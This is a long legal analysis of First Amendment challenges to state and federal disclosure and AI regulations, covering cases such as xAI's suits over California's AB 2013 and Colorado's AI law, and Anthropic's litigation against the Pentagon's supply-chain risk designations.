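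*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. Philip Zauderer promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this, because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate information about his services.

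Courts disagree about how these two tests fit together. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three approaches. Some judges use *Zauderer* for compelled commercial speech generally and *Central Hudson* for restrictions. Others treat *Zauderer* as a narrow exception to *Central Hudson*. A minority would limit *Zauderer* to correcting misleading advertising, because the Supreme Court has applied it only in that context. A judge can also avoid the dispute by upholding a law under *Central Hudson*, since a law that passes that stricter test would also pass *Zauderer*.

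### How *NIFLA* narrowed the lenient test

Businesses used to have little chance of overturning factual disclosure rules. That changed with *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*) in 2018. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the requirement was probably unconstitutional, even though the notice was true.

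Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because it concerned abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." Unlicensed centers had to disclose in their advertisements that they had no license, in as many as 13 languages, so a billboard that said "Choose Life" would also have to carry a 29-word government statement. Thomas thought this requirement would fail even under *Zauderer*.

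Since *NIFLA*, a company can admit that a compelled statement is accurate and still argue that it is controversial. The Court said it was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible," but it did not explain how a new warning could qualify.

The Ninth Circuit has struggled to decide when a required warning is controversial. In 2019 it upheld a rule in Berkeley, California, that made shops warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The judges knew that people disputed the danger, but thought the rule did not force shops to take sides in a heated political controversy. Later panels rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate. Neither chemical is a major political issue, but the panels found the warnings controversial because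 scientists disagreed about the risk.

### Reports on content moderation

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to post their terms of service and send the attorney general a report on them twice a year. Companies had to say whether their rules defined hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference, and to include any definitions. Legislators later added the distribution of controlled substances. Companies also had to report how many posts they had flagged in each category, how many they had acted on, and how many times people had viewed or shared them. Companies that omitted or misstated something important faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

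X sued in September 2023. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused an injunction, reasoning that the law only required companies to identify policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit reversed on September 4, 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024).

Judge Milan Smith accepted that a platform's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, but he thought its opinions about those terms were not. A company that explains whether a post about election fraud counts as misinformation is taking a position on a political dispute, even if its rules already state that position. California called the law a transparency measure, and the judge asked, "transparency into what?" He disagreed that a disclosure is commercial whenever it might influence a customer. On that theory, a state could make a platform publish its managers' political affiliations, since some users would care about those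 too.

The panel therefore applied strict scrutiny, which California did not try to satisfy. Smith suggested that the state could have asked companies whether they moderate certain categories of content without requiring them to define those categories, or asked for a sample of removed posts without the reasons for removal. He did not say that either version would be valid.

His reasoning is persuasive about the definitions but less so about the counts, because the number of posts a company removed is a fact. The panel included the counts because companies had to sort them into the state's categories, but it did not discuss whether a total without categories would be different.

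The ruling also suggests that companies can challenge disclosure laws on their face more easily than the laws in *Moody*. Florida's content-moderation rules might affect a newsfeed and a payment app quite differently, but AB 587 required every covered company to write about the same contested categories. The panel therefore found the same First Amendment problem in every application and did not need a long factual inquiry.

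California settled in February 2025. It agreed that the category provisions violated the First Amendment, promised not to enforce them, and paid about $345,000 toward X's legal fees. Companies must still post their terms of service, a requirement X had not challenged on appeal. New York had passed a similar law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, and X sued over it in June 2025.

An older New York law requires platforms to publish a policy on how they respond to hateful conduct. Free speech scholar Eugene Volokh is among the plaintiffs who challenged it. In August 2025 the Second Circuit asked the state's highest court to clarify what the law requires, including whether a platform must use the state's definition of hateful conduct. A company has a weaker First Amendment claim if it can describe its policy in its own words than if it must use the government's.

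### Reports on risks to children

Less than three weeks before the AB 587 decision, the same three judges ruled on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024). The code covers online services that children are likely to use. Before offering a new feature, a company had to write a report on whether the feature's design could harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content. It then had to make a timed plan to reduce or eliminate the risks. The attorney general could demand the report.

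California argued that the reports would stay confidential. The panel thought the First Amendment still applied, because a company would have to form an opinion about what content is harmful and give it to the government. The company would also have to act on that opinion, which in practice could mean removing lawful material. The judges applied strict scrutiny and thought California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary filters and educating parents.

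In 2024, the Ninth Circuit panel upheld the injunction against the code's risk-report requirement but vacated the rest of the injunction, because the trial judge had not compared the code's valid and invalid applications as *Moody* requires. The judge blocked the whole code again in March 2025, and a year later the Ninth Circuit vacated most of the new injunction. The panel's 2024 reasoning about risk reports remains precedent in the circuit.

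A legislature could separate the duties that the reports combined. A company can describe how its autoplay feature works, or how much data it keeps about a child, without deciding which videos are bad for children. The court objected most strongly to making companies judge other people's speech and then suppress it.

In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled more favorably for a state in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025), holding that an Oregon law requiring drug companies to report on their prices survived intermediate scrutiny. The court treated the reports as commercial speech because they concerned actual or potential sales. But tests designed for advertising are a poor fit for these reports, which companies write because the law requires them to.

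### What AB 2013 requires

California's AB 2013 was the first AI transparency law to face a substantial First Amendment test. It applies to developers that offer generative AI systems to Californians, including systems released since January 2022. Each developer must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets it used. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

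The summary must address twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) sets out in full:

| Subject | What the developer must describe |
|---|---|
| Origin | The sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when the data was collected |
| Contents | The number of data points, in ranges or estimates, and their types |
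| Legal status | Whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information, or aggregate consumer information |
| Use | How the datasets serve the system's purpose, how and why the developer cleaned or modified them, when it first used them, and whether it used synthetic data |

The law does not require developers to publish the datasets or list individual works. It exempts systems used only for security, only for operating aircraft, or for national security purposes.

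### xAI's three objections

xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It asked for an injunction on January 16, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) put trade secrets first. A model is only as good as its training, the company argued, and a developer gains an advantage by finding data that its rivals lack. Many companies might train a legal model on court websites, for example, while one adds a collection of briefs that others do not have. If it had to name that source, competitors could get the same material. xAI said the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them were also secret. It required employees to sign confidentiality agreements and limited who could see the data. California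 offered no compensation, so xAI called the law an unconstitutional taking.

xAI's speech claim relied on *Riley*, *NIFLA* and the AB 587 ruling. The company argued that a law requiring specific statements is content-based and must pass strict scrutiny. It also accused California of viewpoint discrimination, citing a statement in a legislative analysis that the disclosures would help "identify and mitigate biases" in AI systems. xAI argued that the state was trying to change Grok's outputs by putting pressure on the choice of its training data.

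xAI added that the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny. Customers want to know how well a model performs, it said, and it already publishes test results on matters such as political bias. A list of datasets would mainly help competitors. The law also covers old models that few people still use.

Finally, xAI argued that the law is vague because it does not define "dataset" or "data point," and a company cannot tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. The law's list of twelve required topics is also incomplete, so a developer could cover them all and still leave out something the state wanted. The law refers both to data used in training and to data used in development, which may be a larger set.

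The trade-secret and speech arguments are compatible, because a technical detail can be valuable to an engineer and useless to a customer. But both depend on how much detail California demands. xAI had posted a short summary as a precaution and told the court that the summary revealed no trade secrets. If California accepts such summaries, xAI loses very little. Its motion was largely about the risk that the state would ask for more.

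### Why the judge refused an injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the motion on March 4, 2026. He held that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps people compare AI models before choosing one. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data. Bernal saw "nothing political" in that. Some people may use the summaries to avoid models they consider biased, but customers are entitled to choose on that basis too.

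The bias argument failed partly because xAI relied on a statement by the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, that data was "riddled with implicit and explicit biases." Bernal found nothing in the statute itself aimed at changing models' outputs.

The judge chose *Central Hudson* review, although he was inclined to think that the disclosures were factual and uncontroversial, which would have allowed *Zauderer* review. He did so because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* mostly for misleading advertising, and a training-data summary is very different from that.

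Under that test, Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But xAI might later prove that the summaries help customers very little, or that California demanded more than it needed. The company had therefore shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not the required likelihood, so Bernal ruled for California without deciding whether the law is valid.

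The trade-secret claim failed because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough, PPC Land reported. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quoted Bernal criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A company has to tell the judge what its secret is, but it can file the details under seal to keep them from the public.

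Bernal also rejected the vagueness claim for the time being. The term "high-level summary" may be unclear alone, but the law follows it with a list of topics. xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. xAI also asked whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from someone else, but did not claim to license any. Bernal understood xAI to be bringing only an as-applied challenge and declined to answer hypothetical questions, although xAI's motion had also described its vagueness claim as facial.

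The speech ruling's one weak point is the burden of proof. *Central Hudson* requires the state to justify its law, and the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) that the government bears the same burden at the preliminary injunction stage as at trial. The Ninth Circuit applied that principle in 2014, when it upheld an injunction against a California law that made sex offenders report their online identities to the police. xAI can therefore argue that any uncertainty about whether AB 2013 demands more disclosure than necessary should count against California.

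### The appeal and the climate ruling

California told the Ninth Circuit that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In a supporting brief, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups compared the summary to an ingredient label. They argued that artists may want to know whether a developer paid for its training material, and parents whether a dataset contained child sexual abuse images. They asked the court to apply *Zauderer*, which would protect AB 2013 and similar laws better than Bernal's ruling did.

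Free speech advocates have also defended disclosure. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute argues that AI companies control the information the public needs to understand their products.

The court heard argument on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). AB 2013 remains in force. Even if xAI loses, the panel's choice of test will matter to other companies, because a state has much less to prove under *Zauderer*.

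Nine days before the argument, another Ninth Circuit panel issued a decision that helps California. It concerned two 2023 state laws that require large companies to report on climate change. SB 253 covers three groups of emissions. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines Scope 1 as emissions from sources a company owns or controls, and Scope 2 as those from the electricity, heating and similar energy it buys. Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers. SB 261 requires reports on financial risks from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

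Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce challenged both laws. Stempel (2026) reported in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* that they won a partial victory on November 9. The court let California require Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports, which were due the next day, but held that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 were probably unconstitutional.

WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for a divided panel, treated a company's own emissions as commercial facts that investors use. She said the disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets." Companies did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The panel concluded that the requirement probably passed intermediate scrutiny, partly because studies had found that such reporting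 reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. The panel did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

Because Scope 3 emissions come from other businesses, the majority thought reports about them were too loosely connected to the reporting company's own operations to count as commercial speech. It therefore applied strict scrutiny to the reporting requirement. SB 261 failed because it required what the court called "subjective ideological assessments."

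The panel did not apply strict scrutiny to the basic emissions figures, even though climate change is at least as political as AI training. AB 2013 looks more like the Scope 1 requirement than like SB 261, because a developer chooses its training data and uses it to build the product it offers, so the information is closely tied to an ordinary sale. xAI may do better on the last part of *Central Hudson*, where it would help California to have evidence that people use the summaries, comparable to the studies in the climate case.

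A few of the disclosures AB 2013 requires are harder to defend as plain facts. Explaining how a dataset serves a system's purpose requires some interpretation. Whether material is "protected by" copyright is a legal question, and AI companies may worry that answering it will help someone sue them. For a model trained on much of the web, though, the answer is almost certainly yes, since most recent writing and pictures are copyrighted.

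### Mental-health warning labels

Warning labels on social media are more intrusive than training-data summaries, because they make a company tell its users that its product may hurt them. The U.S. Surgeon General called for tobacco-style labels in June 2024. In 2025, Minnesota passed a law requiring a label that warns of possible harm to mental health and directs users to help. New York followed with a labeling law aimed at features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay. Both laws have drawn lawsuits. NetChoice filed the New York case on November 13, 2026.

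States say that these labels are ordinary health warnings. But they cannot easily call the warnings uncontroversial, mainly because scientists and judges still disagree about how much harm social media causes. In the Ohio case over minors' accounts, the Sixth Circuit's judges read the same Surgeon General's advisory and disagreed about whether the evidence justified the law.

Earlier rulings upheld some required labels and blocked others. In March 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld federal rules requiring cigarette packs to carry graphic pictures of smoking's effects. The same month, it left in place an injunction against a Texas rule requiring pornography sites to say their content was potentially "biologically addictive" and harmful to the brain. The court considered the dangers of smoking established and the claims about pornography too contentious for *Zauderer* review. In November 2025 a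 federal judge in Colorado blocked a law requiring social media companies to show minors notices about the effects of social media.

New York might try to avoid the scientific dispute by attributing the warning to the Surgeon General, who did issue one. California tried something similar with glyphosate, proposing a label that said an international agency considered the chemical a probable cause of cancer while the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency did not. The Ninth Circuit rejected even that version. Readers would still take the label as a warning, and sellers who thought the product safe would have to display it.

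The size and timing of a label also matter. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked San Francisco's health warning for sugary drink advertisements because the warning had to fill 20 percent of each advertisement, and the city had not shown why a smaller one would not work. A pop-up that repeatedly interrupts users may face the same objection, even if a line of text in the settings menu would not.

New York may not have to argue that the lenient *Zauderer* test covers health information. In 2001 the Second Circuit applied that test when it upheld Vermont's labeling requirement for light bulbs that contain mercury, even though the state was not trying to correct misleading advertising. In Minnesota, the plaintiffs must also show irreparable harm, which the Eighth Circuit treats as a separate requirement.

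The present rule makes it hard for legislatures to act early. If an industry can defeat a warning by pointing to disagreement among scientists, a state may have to wait until the evidence is overwhelming, and many people may have been hurt by then. But if a state could put any plausible worry on a label, it could make companies advertise its opinions. A label that tells users how to turn off autoplay would alarm them less, but it would avoid much of this dispute.

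### Are facts safer than judgments?

Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be drawing an unstated line. They seem to accept laws that have a company explain how its product works, and to distrust laws that make it call the product harmful or adopt the government's opinions. Sokhansanj and Arnold say this is not a formal rule. The cases support it fairly well, with some important exceptions:

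| What the speaker had to disclose | Kind of statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys | Fact about itself | Probably valid |
| Drug prices in Oregon | Mostly facts about its product | Valid |
| AI training data | Mostly facts about its product | Injunction denied, appeal pending |
| Dangers of smoking | Harm, with settled science | Valid |
| Cancer risk from glyphosate | Harm, with disputed science | Invalid |
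| Climate-related financial risk | Judgment | Probably invalid |
| Definitions of hate speech and similar content | Judgment in the state's categories | Probably invalid, then settled |
| Risk that a design exposes children to harmful content | Judgment about other people's speech | Probably invalid |
| Emissions of suppliers and customers | Estimate about others | Probably invalid |
| Share of donations that reached charity | Fact about itself | Invalid |

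The fundraising case shows that a disclosure law can violate the First Amendment even when the required statement is factual. The Supreme Court treated the fundraisers' appeals as fully protected speech because asking for money for a cause usually involves arguing for it, so the state could not treat them like an ordinary sales pitch. The notice in *NIFLA* was also true, but it concerned somebody else's services and a subject on which the speaker strongly disagreed with the state.

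Scope 3 emissions are another exception, since a supplier's emissions are a matter of fact even if they are hard to measure. The majority objected that the reporting company did not control them. That objection is hard to sustain, because labels often describe what other businesses did. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit upheld a federal rule requiring meat labels to show where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered, though the seller had usually done none of those things. But an animal's birthplace is easier to trace than the emissions of an entire supply chain, and it describes the product being sold.

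Laws that compel companies to disclose their judgments are not always invalid either. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit applied *Zauderer* to a federal rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares. It found no First Amendment violation, but held that regulators had not properly considered the rule's costs and benefits. A company explaining its own financial decision can give its own reasons and doesn't have to say whether it agrees with the government.

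A disclosure rule is most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it asks for verifiable information about the company's own product, has an obvious use for customers or investors, and lets the company describe its practices in its own words. A compelled warning can also survive if the danger is well established. A rule is most vulnerable when it requires the company to predict a social harm or classify other people's speech, even if the report goes only to a regulator. This matters for the safety plans and risk reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require from frontier AI developers, because these documents mix facts with predictions.

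Legislatures that put both in one statute should make the parts easy to separate. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit sent the emissions law back to the trial judge to decide whether the rest of it can stand without Scope 3. WilmerHale warns that if the judge decides it cannot, California could lose the reports it had just won the right to collect.

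## The federal government as ally and as defendant

In most cases so far, a company or trade group sued a state while the federal government stayed out. In 2026 the federal government joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on AI discrimination. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also sued the federal government over its treatment by the Pentagon. Federal support for a suit puts extra pressure on a state, but the federal government is much harder to beat in court than a state attorney general, mainly because judges are reluctant to second-guess it on national security.

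### The task force

On December 11, 2025, the White House issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that it considered too burdensome for AI and to withhold some federal funding from states that had them. Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026) notes exceptions for state laws on children's safety, data center construction and government purchases of AI.

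A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, so the policy relied heavily on lawsuits. On January 9, 2026, the Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce," conflict with federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. Andy Jung of TechFreedom noted in a June article for the Washington Legal Foundation that no other agency had met the order's March deadline. The Commerce Department, for example, still had not published its list of "onerous" state laws.

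Congress could do far more than the task force, because a valid federal statute can preempt, or override, state laws, as Section 230 does. But the Senate voted down a moratorium on state AI laws 99–1 in 2025. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for only three years. Until Congress acts, the department has to challenge state laws one at a time.

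### *xAI v. Weiser*

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, schooling, insurance or health care. It required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination," which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on traits such as race, age or disability. It also required them to tell their business customers, the public and the attorney general how they handled the risk. Penalties could reach $20,000 per violation. The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

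The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* gives the dates of the court filings:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 9 | xAI sued Attorney General Philip Weiser on six constitutional claims |
| April 14 | The case went to Chief Judge Daniel Domenico, because the parties had not all agreed to let a magistrate judge decide it |
| April 24 | The United States asked to join as a plaintiff, Colorado did not object, and Domenico agreed the same day |
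| April 24 | xAI and Colorado jointly asked the court to pause the case and enforcement of the law, and the United States filed a revised version of the request |
| April 27 | Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the revised request |
| May 14 | Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the law |
| August 11 | The attorney general's office proposed rules for the new law |
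| November 16 | xAI had still not asked for a preliminary injunction |

Colorado and its opponents had asked for the pause together, so Jung gave the wrong impression by calling it the task force's first win and writing that the court "fully blocked enforcement." In *Minute Order*, Chung (2026) explained that a pause would save the parties money and would not harm anyone else. He did not address whether xAI was likely to win. No judge has ruled on any of xAI's claims or the department's.

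The agreed pause protects companies better than many injunctions do. Colorado may not punish or even investigate violations that occur before a cutoff date 14 days after the court rules on xAI's future motion for an injunction. Companies therefore need not fear later fines for what they do during the pause, a risk that Ohio's injunction did not clearly remove. The order also covers developers other than xAI. After *CASA*, a judge could hardly have protected them if the state had objected.

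The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts the final rules to file its motion. Unless the court changes the order, Colorado may be unable to enforce even the milder law at first.

### xAI's speech claims

The first of xAI's two speech claims challenged the duty to prevent discrimination. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argued that every choice the company makes in building its Grok model is expressive. The company said that to comply, it would have to retrain Grok, add guardrails or change its training data. One technique from the research literature for changing the data pairs the sentence "he worked as an engineer" with "she worked as an engineer." xAI also argued that its users have a right to receive Grok's unaltered answers.

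xAI also argued that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it forbade some differential treatment while promoting discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." That description leaves out part of the exemption. The law exempted only the use of AI to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants for those purposes. An employer could use AI to find more candidates from an underrepresented group, but the exemption did not mention choosing among them.

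A more basic difficulty with the claim is that laws against discrimination already apply to decisions companies make with software, and a bank should not escape them because it used Grok. xAI's best answer was that Colorado's law went well beyond such decisions. The law covered any AI content "used as a basis" for an important decision, which could include interview questions or a spreadsheet of applicants' schools and grades.

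The second speech claim, against the disclosure duties, looks stronger. xAI would have had to report on discrimination using Colorado's definition, which it disagreed with. The Ninth Circuit had objected to a similar feature of AB 587, California's law on content moderation reports, although Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind courts in Colorado. xAI suggested that the state could test AI models itself and publish the results.

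### The Justice Department's equal-protection claim

The department instead based its argument on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It said that AI outputs "inevitably include disparities" between groups, and that companies facing penalties would adjust their systems by race or sex to remove those disparities. It also called the diversity exemption an unconstitutional double standard, according to *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (Clark, 2026).

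xAI had pleaded an equal-protection claim of its own, and that claim let the department into the case. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the United States has a right to join an equal-protection suit if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The act gives it no such right in a suit that is only about speech. Jung thinks the department would face greater difficulties in cases it had to bring without a private plaintiff.

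If the department had won on equal protection, states would have found it harder to regulate AI systems that produce unequal results. But the ruling would have done little to help a developer challenge a law unrelated to race or sex, such as one on the security of model weights. It also would not have established that a developer's design choices are speech. The federal government may be content to leave that question open, since developers could use a ruling that they are speech against federal rules too.

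### Why Colorado replaced its law

Colorado's leaders wanted to change SB 24-205 long before xAI sued. Polis signed it in May 2024 with stated reservations, and a few weeks later he, Weiser and the bill's sponsor promised to revise it. According to xAI's complaint, Weiser called the law "really problematic" in August 2025. That month the legislature failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the law instead. Polis then set up a working group of business, consumer and labor representatives. The group unanimously agreed on a replacement, which Polis endorsed on March 17, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026).

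xAI filed its suit three weeks later. Legislators then adopted the group's proposal "nearly verbatim," according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, so the suit had little influence on what the new law says.

The suit may have affected the timing of the repeal. Priebe and Riley (2026), in *Colorado's AI Reset*, see the working group and pressure from business as the main causes, but think that the suit and federal pressure hurried the legislature at the end. Even that is uncertain because, although the bill passed within two weeks of its introduction, Colorado often handles difficult bills late in the session, and legislators already had a reason to hurry in the old law's June 30 start date. The pause actually made that date less urgent. The expected rewrite also helps explain why Colorado agreed to the pause. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused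 as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the parties, when they asked for the pause, cited the possibility that legislators would replace the law.

The executive order may have mattered more than the lawsuit. It singled out Colorado's law in December 2025, while the working group was still negotiating, and the replacement law dropped the provisions that the order had criticized most directly. But Colorado's technology companies had objected to the law from the start, so it is hard to say how much federal pressure contributed to the change.

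The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the required impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when AI will help decide their applications, explain its role if the decision goes against them, and let them ask for a human review. Klamann wrote in *Gov. Jared Polis signs new law rewriting Colorado AI regulations targeting discrimination* that the change appears to make xAI's suit moot, leaving the court nothing to decide. EPIC, more cautiously, thought it might make some or all of the claims moot. Developers must still give their business customers technical documentation, including the categories of data they trained on, so xAI could amend its complaint to challenge that requirement. It would then face much the same obstacle as in its California case over training data, where the judge treated similar disclosures as commercial speech.

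### Why TikTok lost

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that made it illegal to distribute or host the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users sued. On January 17, 2025, two days before the ban was to begin, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland*.

The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech protected by the First Amendment. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the government had a reason for the law that did not depend on what anyone said on TikTok. The app collected data on about 170 million American users, and China could force ByteDance to hand it over for spying or blackmail. TikTok replied that China was unlikely to do so and proposed safeguards that would keep the data under American supervision. The Court deferred to the government's prediction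 about China and did not require Congress to choose the least restrictive solution.

The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw on the app. The Court avoided ruling on that reason, which is much closer to regulating content, by finding that Congress would have passed the law just to protect data. The justices stressed that their decision was narrow. Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that the Court was right not to consider secret evidence that the government had withheld from the companies.

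*TikTok* would help the government defend a restriction on an American developer if the restriction concerned stolen model weights or leaked data rather than the model's answers. The developer could argue that no foreign adversary controls it, but a court would probably still apply intermediate scrutiny and give considerable weight to official predictions about the danger.

Three days after the Court ruled against TikTok, Donald Trump took office and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the ban while negotiations over a sale continued.

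### Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In a later dispute, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In March 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security, for example through sabotage.

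The Pentagon used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit:

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | Federal trial court | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Preliminary injunction for Anthropic, March 26 | Request to pause the designation refused, April |
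| Later ruling | Designation unlawful, August | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25 |

In San Francisco, Anthropic claimed that the Pentagon had retaliated against it for its speech. The government generally may not punish people for protected speech, even by taking away something they had no right to, such as a contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court applied that rule to a Kansas trash hauler who said he had lost his contract for criticizing the county's commissioners. The plaintiff must show that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same anyway.

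A developer bringing this claim does not have to argue that a model's output is speech. Anthropic could rely instead on its own public disagreement with the government. The main dispute was over the Pentagon's motive, and Judge Rita Lin found plenty of evidence against the Pentagon. Officials had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic after designating it a risk, and had said that the two sides were "very close." They had also considered using the Defense Production Act against the company, which would have meant that its technology was essential to national security. Lin thought these actions were inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own software.

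Lin therefore ruled for Anthropic without a trial. She wrote in her 59-page decision that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (quoted in Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She also held that the government had violated due process by not giving Anthropic a proper chance to respond before it acted.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. When it refused to pause the other designation in April, it weighed what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, as quoted by MeriTalk. Its reasoning resembles that of *Winter*, the Navy sonar case. The court also gave a company's financial losses much less weight than the Sixth Circuit did in the Tennessee case, where the Sixth Circuit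 treated the cost of obeying a state law as irreparable harm.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough grounds to see a security risk in keeping Claude in its systems, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined the opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

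Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations under different statutes, but they take very different views of the same dispute. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. In an appeal from Lin's ruling, the government could use that finding to argue that it would have acted against Anthropic whatever the company had said. Anthropic could answer that Lin had evidence of what officials were really thinking.

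For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop defense contractors from using it in Pentagon work. But in the San Francisco case, the Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, including other federal agencies, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That concession may help Anthropic keep customers who might otherwise drop Claude to be safe.

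### The June export-control order

On June 12, 2026, while both of Anthropic's cases were pending, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode as part of a de facto licensing system, even though an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

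It is not clear whether anyone challenged the withdrawal in court. A lawsuit would have had little time to help, since the models were back after 19 days. It would also have been difficult. Companies usually sue federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary or poorly explained decisions, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from such review, so Anthropic would have had to rely largely on constitutional claims. It could have cited *Bernstein*, the encryption case, but that opinion binds no court and concerned code that people could read.

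### How far a developer can resist

A developer has the best chance against the federal government when officials have openly punished it for what it said. Anthropic won in San Francisco because the Pentagon's conduct did not fit its stated reason. A more careful agency would leave less evidence of retaliation, or could simply stop buying the product. The Yale Journal on Regulation noted that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels instead of using a rarely invoked security statute. Anthropic would still have lost the business, but it would have had much less to challenge in court.

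The federal government also has more ways to act than a state usually does. A company that blocks a state law has often removed the whole threat, at least for a while. Anthropic defeated one federal designation but remained under another, and a different department issued the export-control order under separate legal powers. Each new action can require a new lawsuit, perhaps in a different court.

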